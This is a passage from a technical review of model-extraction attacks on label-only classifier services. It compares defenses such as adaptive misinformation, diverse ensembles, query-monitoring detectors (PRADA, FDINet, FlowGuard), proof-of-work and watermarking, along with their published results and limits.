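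### Why distorting probabilities doesn't help

Many defenses distort the probabilities but keep the top class, so customers still get the right label. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) proposes lowering the large probabilities and raising the small ones in a way that is hard to reverse. At one setting of the paper's formula, an answer of 0.62 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.08 for truck becomes 0.44, 0.36 and 0.19.

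Distorting a model's probabilities is meant to make the attacker discard them and use only the top label. This can greatly increase the number of samples an attacker needs. On handwritten digits, a copy trained on undistorted probabilities agreed with the target on 97% of test images after 300 samples, while one trained on labels reached 96% with 19,200. But a service that returns only labels already forces the attacker to work from labels, so the distortion adds no protection. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, found that deceptive perturbation was only marginally better than no defense when the attacker used the top label.

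*HoneypotNet* (2025) replaces the target's last layer with one that poisons the output probabilities, so that a model trained on them learns a hidden backdoor. A label-only attacker would see the poisoning only where it changes the top class.

### What a wrong label costs

Let $f(x)$ be the model's own label for input $x$ and $g(x)$ the label the service returns. The cost to customers depends on the flip rate on honest traffic,

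$$\varphi=\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[g(x)\neq f(x)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of honest customers' inputs. Every flip of a correct label is an error for some customer. If the service flips labels at random, to any of the other $K-1$ classes with equal probability, its accuracy changes from $a$ to

$$a'=a(1-\varphi)+(1-a)\frac{\varphi}{K-1}.$$

The last term covers the rare flips that correct a mistake. With ten classes and 95% accuracy, a flip rate of 1% lowers accuracy to 94.1%, and a rate of 10% lowers it to 85.6%. At a 1% flip rate, a service that answers a million queries a day from honest users would change 10,000 of those labels.

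Oliynyk and colleagues tested their attacks against two defenses, each set to change about 1% of labels, a level they considered acceptable. Grana's defense adds noise to the input before classifying it. Cao and Gong's region-based classifier returns the most common label in a small region around the input. In most cases, the substitute's performance fell by no more than 1 point. They conclude that no current defense of this kind protects an image classifier against label-only attacks. Their test doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because it covered only two defenses at one rate of label changes, and neither was designed to single out an attacker's queries.

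The substitute loses so little because training averages over many labels. Suppose an attacker sends 45,000 pictures, 4,500 of them cats, to a service with ten classes that flips 1% of its labels at random. The substitute's training set has about 4,455 cats labeled "cat" and about five with each wrong label, such as "truck". Training with cross-entropy moves the substitute's output for a typical cat toward the average of these labels, about 0.99 for cat and 0.001 for truck, so the top class is still right. With unlimited data, random flips would change the top class only if the service flipped more than 90% of the labels. Much lower rates do harm in practice, because the attacker has a limited number of labels and a large network can memorize the wrong ones.

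*On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested a flip rate of 10% on classifiers for items in a network, such as linked documents. Its label-only attack still did better than the rival attacks. This is weaker evidence that the attack withstands flipping than a small loss of accuracy would be, because the flips affected the rivals too.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that flipping labels at a constant rate doesn't work, as their noisy-label theorem implies, and that the probability of a wrong label should depend on the input. They discuss a defense for linear classifiers that draws new weights for every query from a bell curve around average weights. Its randomness depends on the input because labels vary most near the boundary. But for any input off the average classifier's boundary, more than half the draws give that classifier's label, so an attacker can still learn the average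 classifier from many answers.

*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) describes another input-dependent defense, the boundary differentially private layer. It flips a two-class label only when the input lies within a set distance of the decision boundary, with a probability of nearly one half (0.48 in one experiment). If 3% of honest users' inputs lie that close, the service flips about 1.4% of their labels. An attacker who sends ordinary inputs gets the same small share of wrong labels, so this defense mainly hinders attackers who deliberately query near the boundary, as in a halving search.

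### Wrong labels only for unusual inputs

A provider would prefer to give wrong labels only to attackers. Suppose a detector flags a share $r_{\text{honest}}$ of honest inputs and $r_{\text{attack}}$ of the attacker's, and the service changes the label of a flagged input with probability $p$. The two flip rates are then

$$\varphi_{\text{honest}}=p\,r_{\text{honest}},\qquad \varphi_{\text{attack}}=p\,r_{\text{attack}}.$$

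The defense is useful only if the detector flags the attacker's inputs far more often than honest ones.

**Adaptive Misinformation**, by Kariyappa and Qureshi, uses the target's own confidence as the detector. The provider also trains the target on unrelated images, with the goal of giving every class the same probability on them, so that unusual inputs produce low confidence. A second model, the misinformation model, learns to give wrong answers. The service combines the target's probabilities $p(x)$ with the misinformation model's $\tilde p(x)$:

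$$p'(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p(x)+\alpha\,\tilde p(x),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(p_{\max}-\tau)}}.$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the target's highest class probability, $\tau$ is the threshold and $\nu$ is 1,000, which in effect makes $\alpha$ a switch. Its value is about 0.00005 when $p_{\max}$ is 0.01 above the threshold and 0.99995 when it is 0.01 below. The provider can compute all this internally and return only the top class.

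Kariyappa and Qureshi report that their defense lowers accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%, but the loss was larger in the test where it most outperformed a rival defense. In that test, on 17 kinds of flower, an attacker using probabilities got a copy with only 14.3% accuracy, but accuracy for honest users fell from 98.2% to about 91%. The *Knockoff Nets* attack was even weaker when it used only the top label. For an attacker who altered a few seed images, however, labels sometimes worked better than the distorted probabilities.

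**An ensemble of diverse models** avoids false answers altogether. In Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, the provider trains five models together to be accurate on the training data and to disagree on unrelated images. The training loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_{CE}(\hat y_i,y)+\lambda\,\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\big(\cos(\tilde y_a,\tilde y_b)\big),$$

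where $\hat y_i$ is model $i$'s answer on a training image with class $y$, $\tilde y_a$ and $\tilde y_b$ are two models' answers on an unrelated image, and the cosine is 1 when those answers point in the same direction. A secret function of the image then selects which model answers. Two similar unrelated images can thus get labels from different models, which leaves the attacker with a patchwork that has no simple boundary to learn.

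The table shows the label-only results with 50,000 queries for *Knockoff Nets*, which sent real images from another dataset, and the results for an attack that altered seed images. Each cell gives accuracy without the defense, then with it.

| Task | Target | Copy, other real images | Copy, altered seed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.49% / 99.50% | 61.20% / 41.25% | 81.53% / 72.64% |
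| Clothing | 91.02% / 91.01% | 28.60% / 15.64% | 70.97% / 66.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.83% / 94.35% | 73.64% / 54.98% | 18.99% / 20.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.87% / 74.83% | 28.50% / 24.69% | 4.23% / 3.75% |
| 17 kinds of flower | 95.15% / 95.22% | 56.25% / 28.68% | 11.76% / 11.03% |

The defense barely affects honest users, while copies made with other real images lose 4 to 28 points. It works less well against attacks that use altered seed images, which stay close to the training data. All these attacks were fairly weak even without the defense, and only the flower copy started from pretrained weights. By comparison, Raj and Varma's pretrained substitute agreed with a CIFAR-10 target on over 90% of test images after 5,000 label-only queries.

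The ensemble works because its models are trained to disagree. When the attacker could see probabilities, five ordinary models lowered the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy only from 85.39% to 84.25%, while five trained to disagree lowered it to 68.50%. In the same comparison, Adaptive Misinformation left the copy at 77.2% when tuned to about the same accuracy for honest users as the ensemble.

Kariyappa and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the ensemble. This attacker sends five randomly rotated, shifted or recolored versions of each image, hoping to reach different models, and averages the returned probabilities, which takes five times as many queries. The copy's accuracy rose from 41.16% to 50.98% on CIFAR-100, close to the 53.04% without a defense, and from 30.15% to 54.78% on flowers. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 68.50% to 63.89%. Kariyappa and colleagues didn't test a label-only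 version of this attack, which would have to take a vote instead of an average.

**MisGUIDE**, by Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024), in *MisGUIDE*, targets data-free attacks. Its detector is a separate vision transformer, pretrained on a large image collection and then trained on the target's data. The transformer turns each image into a list of 1,024 numbers, $z$. For each class $c$, the provider computes the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of these lists, and flags a query if its distance from the nearest class,

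$$\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c),$$

exceeds a threshold. A flagged query gets a random answer with probability $p$ and the target's real answer otherwise. Gurve and colleagues chose $p=0.7$.

They tested both this defense and Adaptive Misinformation on CIFAR-10 against the label-only version of DisGUIDE.

| Defense | Honest accuracy | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 87.5% |
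| Adaptive Misinformation | 77.2% | 22.6% |
| MisGUIDE | 91.8% | 27.3% |

Both defenses ruined the copy, but they reduced accuracy on honest images by very different amounts. The comparison doesn't show which is better, since Adaptive Misinformation can lose less accuracy with a lower threshold. MisGUIDE's loss of 3.7 points suggests that its detector flagged roughly 6% of honest images, assuming the target would otherwise have classified nearly all of those correctly.

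DisGUIDE may be unusually sensitive to random labels because they can keep its two substitutes disagreeing, and the generator then keeps producing images that don't improve them. An attacker who knew how MisGUIDE works could repeat each query and take a vote, as described earlier, because the service draws a new random number every time. With ten classes and $p=0.7$, about 37% of the answers to a flagged query would be the target's real label, which is enough for the vote to succeed. But repeating each query 20 times would multiply an already large query count by 20, and the service could block the vote by making its random answer depend only on the image, so that repeated queries get the same answer. Gurve and colleagues don't describe a test with an attacker who knew of the defense.

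### Attackers whose queries look ordinary

These detectors rely on the attacker having poor data. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a provider shouldn't flag images that resemble its problem domain, whether they are real photographs or pictures from a diffusion model, because honest customers send such images too.

Their target models treated the generated pictures much like ordinary ones. The three CIFAR-10 targets assigned 88.46%, 91.40% and 96.78% of them to the class named in the prompt, close to their accuracy on real test images. A detector that flags low-confidence inputs would probably miss most of these pictures, so the attacker would get the target's real labels. An ensemble trained to agree on real cats should also mostly agree on convincing generated ones.

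Detecting generated images of the target's own classes is harder than detecting the images in the published tests. MisGUIDE's detector ranks a random CIFAR-100 image as more unusual than a random CIFAR-10 image 98% of the time, but those two datasets share no classes, whereas a generated cat belongs to one of the target's classes. None of the three defense papers tests pictures from a text-to-image model, so the size of this weakness is unknown. A provider could train a detector specifically for generated images, but would then give wrong answers to honest customers who upload them.

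An attacker limited to unrelated photographs is worse off. Kariyappa and Qureshi note that an attacker could use the target's confidence to identify the genuine answers and keep only those, but a label-only attacker doesn't see that confidence. The attacker could still choose photographs that a public pretrained model places close to the target's classes, which should raise the share of genuine answers.

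### Changing how the provider trains the model

Some providers might train a model from scratch in the hope that an attacker's pretrained substitute will fit it less well. Atli and colleagues had found such targets harder to copy. In the 2025 experiment, training from scratch reduced a ResNet-18 substitute's fidelity by 2 points with 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, but it also reduced the provider's accuracy by 3.5 points. When the attacker's substitute also started from random weights and trained on generated pictures, the ResNet-34 trained from scratch was easier to copy than the pretrained one (68.34% fidelity versus 51.01%).

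Wang and colleagues, who developed StolenLoRA, propose a defense for models adapted with LoRA. The provider trains two adapters, $A$ and $B$, to be accurate but to differ in their probabilities, by minimizing

$$L_{CE}(A)+L_{CE}(B)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B),$$

where KL measures how far apart the two adapters' answers are. The service picks one of them at random for each query. On 200 bird species, with 10,000 queries and the same pretrained network on both sides, the accuracy of the *Knockoff Nets* copy fell from 70.90% to 20.78%. StolenLoRA lost 23 points with random pictures but under 10 with its disagreement filter, which takes many labels from the prompts instead of the target. The undefended accuracies match those of the attacks with probabilities, so these are probably not label-only results.

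Because the choice is random, an attacker can again gain by repeating queries. If the two adapters give different labels for a picture, five identical queries have a 94% chance of revealing both. The attacker could then leave that picture out of the training set. Wang and colleagues call the defense preliminary and didn't test it against such an attacker.

Beowulf, a 2024 defense, reshapes the target's decision regions instead. The provider adds a dummy class made from random and adversarial noise, which makes the real classes' regions narrower and more complicated. This should interfere most with queries that resemble noise or lie near the boundary, and less with natural pictures well inside a class.

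The table compares the defenses with published results. Its rows for Adaptive Misinformation, the diverse ensemble and MisGUIDE show label-only results on CIFAR-10. The studies mostly report the copy's accuracy rather than its fidelity, but the earlier bounds imply that MisGUIDE lowered fidelity by at least 51 points in its test, and that the ensemble lowered it by at least 8 points in the CIFAR-10 test with other real images.

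| Defense | Cost to honest users | Drop in the copy's accuracy | Tried against an attacker who knew of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive perturbation | No labels changed | None if the service already returns only labels | Yes, taking the top label avoids it |
| Input noise, region-based classifier | About 1% of labels changed | At most 1 point in most cases | None reported |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 18.3 points of accuracy | 64.9 points (DisGUIDE) | Discussed, not tested |
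| Ensemble of diverse models | 0.5 points of accuracy | 18.7 points (*Knockoff Nets*) | Yes, but with probabilities |
| MisGUIDE | 3.7 points of accuracy | 60.2 points (DisGUIDE) | None reported |
| Two diversified adapters | Depends on $\lambda$ | 10 to 50 points on birds, probably with probabilities | None reported |

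## Can a provider recognize the queries?

A provider can often detect an attack from the queries alone when the attacker sends synthetic or slightly altered images. Detection works much less well when the attacker sends images like those customers send. Every detector also risks flagging honest customers, who can far outnumber attackers on a large service.

Monitoring doesn't depend on what the service returns, because the provider sees every query in full and can use everything the target computes about it, including the probabilities it withholds. *FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares eleven defenses and finds that all six that monitor queries work for a label-only service, but lists the other five as unsuitable. Four of these change the answers, and the fifth, proof-of-work, makes clients do extra computing before they get an answer. Ruling out all five is too strict, because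 three of them (Adaptive Misinformation, the ensemble of diverse models and proof-of-work) can also return labels only.

### PRADA: distances between one client's queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, detect attacks from the distances between a client's queries. Distances between ordinary images roughly follow a bell curve, while an attacker who alters images tends to produce the same few distances again and again. For example, Papernot and colleagues' attack moves each of a digit image's 784 pixels by 0.1. The altered image therefore lies $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$ from the original, or less where pixels reach the edge of their range. PRADA works as follows:

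1. The target labels a new query, and the provider measures its distance to the nearest stored query that came from the same client and got the same label.
2. The provider adds this distance to the client's list. To save memory, it stores the image only if the distance is large enough.
3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, the provider removes outliers and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, a standard test of whether numbers follow a bell curve:
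$$W=\frac{\big(\sum_i a_i d_{(i)}\big)^2}{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$
Here $d_{(i)}$ are the distances in increasing order, $\bar d$ is their mean, and the constants $a_i$ come from the values expected under a bell curve.
4. If $W$, which is at most 1, falls below a threshold, the provider raises an alarm.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs. On digits, it raised no false alarms and detected Papernot and colleagues' attack after 120 queries, the first 100 of which were unaltered seed images. It needed 5,560 queries to detect Tramèr and colleagues' line-search attack, but the first 5,000 were random inputs.

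Attacks on a traffic-sign classifier were harder to tell from honest use. The threshold that gave no false alarms missed one of four attacks. A higher threshold caught it, but also flagged many honest queries from a simulated car that sent a series of pictures of each sign as it approached. Pictures of the same sign are close to each other and far from pictures of other signs, so their distances, like those of attack queries, don't follow a bell curve.

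### FDINet: comparing internal activations

FDINet compares each query with the target's training data instead of with the client's other queries. The provider first chooses some training images that the target classifies with high confidence, 100 per class for CIFAR-10, as anchors. When a query $x$ gets label $c$, the provider computes

$$I_j^{\,l}=\big\lVert F^{\,l}(x)-F^{\,l}(x_{c,j})\big\rVert_2 ,$$

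where $F^{\,l}$ is the target's internal activation at layer $l$ and $x_{c,j}$ is the $j$-th anchor of that class. With five layers, this gives 500 distances. A small classifier, trained on the target's training images and on images from another source, uses them to decide whether the query looks like an attack. The provider averages these decisions over a batch of 50 or 500 queries and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

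The table shows the share of attack batches that each detector caught in Yao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Queries | PRADA, batches of 500 | FDINet, batches of 50 | FDINet, batches of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Altered seed images | 100% | 89.9% | 91% |
| Juuti and colleagues | Altered seed images | 100% | 93.1% | 93% |
| *Knockoff Nets* | CINIC-10 images | 28% | 80.3% | 90% |
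| ActiveThief | CINIC-10 images | 39% | 82.0% | 92% |
| DFME | Synthetic images | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| DaST | Synthetic images | 19% | 98.0% | 100% |
| False alarms | Honest images | 36% in most tests | 1.7% to 4.1% | 0% |

PRADA flagged an attacker's real photographs and DFME's synthetic images about as often as legitimate queries, so it was useful only against altered images. *ES Attack* (2020) also reports that PRADA detected none of 300,000 synthetic digit images.

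FDINet's results for CINIC-10 images are probably too favorable, because Yao and colleagues trained the detector on other CINIC-10 images, and a provider wouldn't normally have images from the attacker's source. On a face dataset, where the detector and the attacker used images from different collections, FDINet still caught 84% to 97% of batches of 50 real photographs. But the honest clients in these tests sent only images from the target's own dataset. A detector that flags CINIC-10 images would also flag an honest customer who sends similar pictures of the same ten classes.

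FDINet can also look for clients who work together. The provider uses a statistical test to compare the distances from two clients' queries and links the clients if it finds no significant difference. In a simulation with 100 clients, 2 to 20 of them working together, Yao and colleagues report an accuracy above 91%. This figure is hard to interpret. If it covers all pairs of clients, a detector that never linked anyone would score at least 96%. If it covers only pairs of attackers, as the printed formula implies, it doesn't count honest clients who were wrongly linked. Each client also sent 50,000 queries, enough for a complete attack by itself, so the simulation doesn't test an attack divided among many clients.

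### FlowGuard: scoring each query alone

Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, avoid the problem of multiple accounts by ignoring who sent the query. They designed the detector for systems that protect energy networks and label traffic only as "attack" or "benign". The provider trains a model called a normalizing flow on legitimate data. The flow gradually transforms an input $x$ into a point $z_0$ in a cloud of random noise with a known density $p_0$. The likelihood of the input is then

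$$\log p(x)=\log p_0(z_0)-\int_0^1 \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial z}\right)dt ,$$

where $v$ is the direction and speed of the transformation. The integral corrects for how much the flow stretches or compresses the space along the way. The provider blocks any query whose likelihood is below a threshold.

Schwarzer and colleagues tested FlowGuard on CIFAR-10 with 200 benign images and 200 synthetic queries from each of two data-free attacks. They sent the attack queries first from one client and then from 100.

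| Attack | Detector | Detected, one client | Detected, 100 clients | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | PRADA | 84.0% | 0% | 0% |
| MAZE | FDINet | 54.5% | 50.0% | 53% |
| MAZE | FlowGuard | 96.5% | 96.5% | 17% |
| DisGUIDE | PRADA | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
| DisGUIDE | FDINet | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| DisGUIDE | FlowGuard | 100% | 100% | 17% |

FlowGuard's advantage over PRADA and FDINet is smaller than this comparison suggests. The 200 queries were spread over 100 clients, so each client sent about two, which gave PRADA far too few distances between queries to test. DisGUIDE usually sends 8 million queries, which would be 80,000 per client. The comparison also counts individual queries, while FDINet needs batches. In Yao and colleagues' own tests, FDINet flagged up to about a third of individual CIFAR-10 images from honest clients, and averaging over batches removed most of these false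 alarms.

A service that blocked 17% of honest queries would be unusable for most customers. A lower threshold would block fewer of them and should only slightly reduce detection of DisGUIDE, whose queries almost all had lower likelihoods than the honest images. It would miss more of MAZE's queries. Schwarzer and colleagues ran each test once, did not test real photographs, and warn that an attacker who knew of the detector could narrow the gap in likelihood.

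### Monitoring text traffic

Detectors for images don't transfer well to text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied PRADA to text queries, and PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers.

Their own detector compares a window of 1,500 queries with past honest traffic. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the provider computes the maximum mean discrepancy,

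$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are past honest queries, $y$ and $y'$ are queries from the window, and $k$ is higher for more similar texts. If the two groups have the same distribution, texts are as similar across groups as within them and the result is near zero. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing honest traffic with other honest traffic, so it needs no examples of attacks.

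The detector falsely flagged 0.3% of windows with no attack queries and caught every window that contained only attack queries. It caught 93.7% of windows in which attack queries made up 10% of the total, and 59.0% of windows in which they made up 5%.

Liu and colleagues present this as a detector for language-model services, but it uses only the queries, so it would work the same way for a classifier that returns labels. Their fourteen tests include queries from Krishna and colleagues' attack on BERT classifiers and from MeaeQ. Other tests use attacks on models that generate text, and the figures above are averages over all fourteen. In the classifier tests, honest queries came from the task's own dataset, such as movie reviews, and attack queries came from Wikipedia. A real service would receive more varied honest queries, which should make attacks harder to detect.

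Small attacks are also easy to miss in a service's combined traffic. MeaeQ copied a movie-review classifier with 320 queries. On a service that receives a million queries a day, those queries would be 0.03% of one day's traffic, far below the 5% at which the detector missed four in ten windows.

### When attackers and customers send the same inputs

*MISLEADER* (2025) notes that most defenses assume an attacker's queries differ from normal data. Like the wrong-label defenses described earlier, query monitoring is therefore weak against an attacker who sends photographs of the target's subject or convincing generated pictures. The tests of PRADA, FDINet and FlowGuard described above don't include diffusion-generated pictures of the target's own classes, so they don't show how often such queries would trigger an alarm.

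Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, makes this objection precise. Suppose that in a share $\pi$ of weeks, some group of honest accounts sends queries with the same statistical pattern as the attacker's accounts, independently of the other traffic. Then any test that raises false alarms in at most a share $\alpha$ of weeks can detect the attack at most $\alpha/\pi$ of the time. With $\alpha=1\%$ and $\pi=20\%$, this limit is 5%. No detector that uses only the queries can exceed it, because it would have to distinguish honest traffic from attack traffic with the same statistical pattern.

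Spreading queries over many accounts weakens detection further, because each account provides less evidence. Khilar simulated this with real chat traffic and 50 attacking accounts. Detectors that examined one account at a time caught almost nothing. Detectors that looked for groups of accounts with similar queries caught the simplest attacks in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. But the attackers made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in these tests, and Khilar found no usable detector when their share was 2.5% or less. The detectors also flagged honest customers who were testing a model from several accounts about as often as they flagged attackers.

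Attackers do use many accounts, at least against models that write text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic responded with classifiers that look for suspicious traffic patterns and stricter verification for some types of account. Verification gives a provider evidence about the account holder that the queries don't contain.

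### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Suppose a service has 100,000 clients, of whom 50 are attackers, and a detector catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest clients. It flags 45 attackers and about 1,000 honest clients, so only 4.3% of its alarms are correct. In general, if a share $\pi$ of clients are attackers, $t$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

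$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

For half the alarms to be correct in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.045%, or about one honest client in 2,200. The published tests are too small to show such a low rate. If a detector raised no alarms on 100 independent honest clients, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.045%, a provider would have to test about 6,700 honest clients without an alarm.

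A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can still be useful as a first filter. If a second, independent check also catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest clients, about 40 attackers and 10 honest clients remain flagged. But two checks on the same queries will often make the same mistakes, so the second should use other evidence, such as payment details or a conversation with the customer.

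The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds. Juuti and colleagues suggest blocking the client or returning the second or third most likely class. Wrong labels are harder for an attacker to notice than a block, but an honest customer flagged by mistake is also less likely to notice them and complain.

### Making queries slower or more expensive

Query limits and prices don't require the provider to identify an attacker. With a cap of 1,000 queries per day, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes ten days from one account, and one that needs 8 million takes 22 years. The cap is only as effective as the provider's ability to stop one customer from opening many accounts. Khilar describes two campaigns against text services in which accounts averaged several hundred exchanges per day in one and about six in the other. A daily cap low enough to affect the second campaign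 would make the service useless for many customers.

Higher prices have a similar problem, because an honest customer would pay as much as an attacker for the same number of queries. To make 10,000 queries cost 10,000 dollars, a provider would have to charge one dollar per query, hundreds of times the past prices given earlier.

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) try to make attackers spend more computing time than honest customers. Before releasing a label, the service sends the client a piece of text as a puzzle. The client has to find a second piece of text such that the hash of the two combined starts with $k$ zeros in binary. This takes $2^k$ attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The service can check the solution by computing a single hash.

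The number of zeros depends on how much information the client's queries reveal. To estimate this, the provider divides its training data among 50 to 250 models and compares their predictions on each query. The more the predictions differ, the more information the answer is assumed to reveal. The provider adds up these amounts for each client and compares the total with what an honest client's queries would reveal over the same number of queries. The required time grows exponentially with the difference.

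The table shows the time to get all the answers, with and without the puzzles. The honest client sends random images from the target's distribution.

| Task | Client's images | Queries | Without puzzles | With puzzles | Slowdown | Fidelity of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Honest client | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 1.1 times | – |
| Digits | Unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 289 times | 99.0% |
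| Digits | Same distribution as the target's data | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 1.1 times | 99.6% |
| Digits | Synthetic | 2 million | 4.0 hours | 3.2 days | 19 times | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Honest client | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 1.2 times | – |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 images | 30,000 | 8.2 minutes | 23.9 hours | 174 times | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same distribution as the target's data | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 1.2 times | 92.2% |
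| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 9 times | 88.0% |

The puzzles slowed the attackers with the best images no more than they slowed honest clients, and these attackers made the most faithful copies using only labels. The puzzles slowed attackers with unrelated photographs by a factor of hundreds, but the CIFAR-10 attack still took only a day and produced a copy with nearly 89% fidelity. An attacker with several computers can also solve several puzzles at once.

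The defense leaves every label unchanged, but an honest customer whose images differ from the training data would face the same long waits as an attacker. Dziedzic and colleagues tested honest clients only with images from the target's distribution. They suggest setting the difficulty separately for each query, so that opening more accounts wouldn't make an attack easier, but they leave this for future work.

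## Can a provider prove that a model was copied?

A provider can sometimes get strong statistical evidence that a rival's model is a copy, even if that model returns only labels. This evidence comes after the theft, so it can't prevent the copying. A thief can also weaken the evidence by training the copy further, and a dishonest provider can fabricate it.

A provider can use three main kinds of evidence. A watermark is an odd response that the provider trains into the target. A fingerprint is a set of inputs near the target's decision boundary, along with the labels the target already gives them. Dataset inference tests whether the suspect model behaves differently on the provider's private training data than on other data.

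Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe a procedure that covers all three. For watermarks and fingerprints, the provider chooses test inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with expected labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and makes a sealed, dated record of them. In a later dispute, a judge sends the inputs to the suspect model $s$ and computes the match rate

$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big(s(x_i)=y_i\big).$$

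The judge accepts the claim if $M$ is above a threshold fixed in advance and the provider's record is older than any record the suspect model's owner has made. The test needs only labels from the suspect model, and the owner need not know about it.

### Why copies lose ordinary watermarks

A simple watermark is a set of unrelated pictures with arbitrary labels, such as abstract patterns that the target is trained to label "truck". A thief who queries the target with ordinary photographs never sends such patterns, so the target's answers may contain no trace of the watermark.

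Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show this with a tiny network. Its ordinary inputs are two numbers between 0 and 1, and it should answer 1 when $x_1+x_2>1$. As a watermark, it also answers 1 when $x_2=-1$, which never happens in ordinary use. With $R(v)=\max(0,v)$, the network answers 1 when this score is positive:

$$R(x_1)+2R(x_2)-R(x_2+2)+1 .$$

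For ordinary inputs the score equals the intended $x_1+x_2-1$. At $x_2=-1$ it equals $x_1$, so the watermark works. A copy trained on ordinary inputs learned the score $0.96\,R(x_1)+1.08\,R(x_2)-1$. This is close to the original score for ordinary inputs, but at $x_2=-1$ it is at most −0.04, so the copy answers 0 and does not reproduce the watermark.

### Tying the watermark to the normal task

Jia and colleagues' entangled watermarks make the target use the same internal features for watermark inputs and ordinary ones. The provider might add a small white square to pictures of the digit 1 and label them "9". During training, the provider measures how well the network's activations separate these pictures from real nines, using the soft nearest neighbor loss:

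$$\text{SNNL}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;g_j=g_i}e^{-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2/T}} .$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation for picture $i$, $g_i$ is its group (watermark or real nine), and $T$ sets how quickly a picture's influence fades with distance. If each picture's close neighbors all belong to its own group, the fraction is near 1 and the loss is near 0. If half the weight falls on the other group, the loss is 0.69. The provider subtracts a multiple of this loss from the usual training loss, which pushes the two groups' activations together. A thief who copies how the target recognizes real nines should then also copy part of its response to the white square.

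The table shows how much of each watermark survived in the copies. Each figure is the rate at which a copy gave the planted label minus the rate for a model without a watermark, in percentage points.

| Task | Ordinary watermark | Entangled watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.31 | 65.68 |
| Clothing | 8.96 | 58.10 |
| Clothing, ResNet | 5.68 | 24.63 |
| Spoken words | 3.55 | 41.65 |
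| CIFAR-10 | 7.83 | 18.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.31 | 21.55 |

On average, 38 points survived with entanglement and 6 without it, and entanglement lowered the target's accuracy by 0.81 points. The CIFAR-10 result is weak, since even the target gave the planted label only 25.74 points more often than an unmarked model did. The copies' figure has a margin of 12.3 points, so some copies would barely show the watermark.

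These attackers also had the target's own training inputs and knew its architecture. They trained with cross-entropy, which works with labels or probabilities, so the table isn't specifically evidence about label-only theft. A copy trained on unrelated photographs might inherit less of the watermark.

In *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the provider simulates a theft by training a copy on the target model's answers. The provider then checks whether the copy gives the planted labels and adjusts the target's weights so that the next simulated copy gives them more often. The simulated thief sees probabilities and has the target's training data, so the simulation doesn't closely match a label-only attack.

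DAWN, a 2021 method by Szyller and colleagues, fits label-only services better. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the service gives wrong labels to a small share of each client's queries and keeps a record of them. These wrong labels are the watermark, so a thief who trains a model on the answers trains it directly on the watermark. A secret key and the image determine the wrong label, so repeating the query or altering it slightly doesn't reveal the correct one. The drawback is that honest customers also get some wrong labels.

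### Removing a watermark afterwards

Jia and colleagues found their watermarks hard to remove. On two tasks, a thief who switched off rarely used units had to lose more than 40 points of accuracy to bring the watermark's success rate below 20%.

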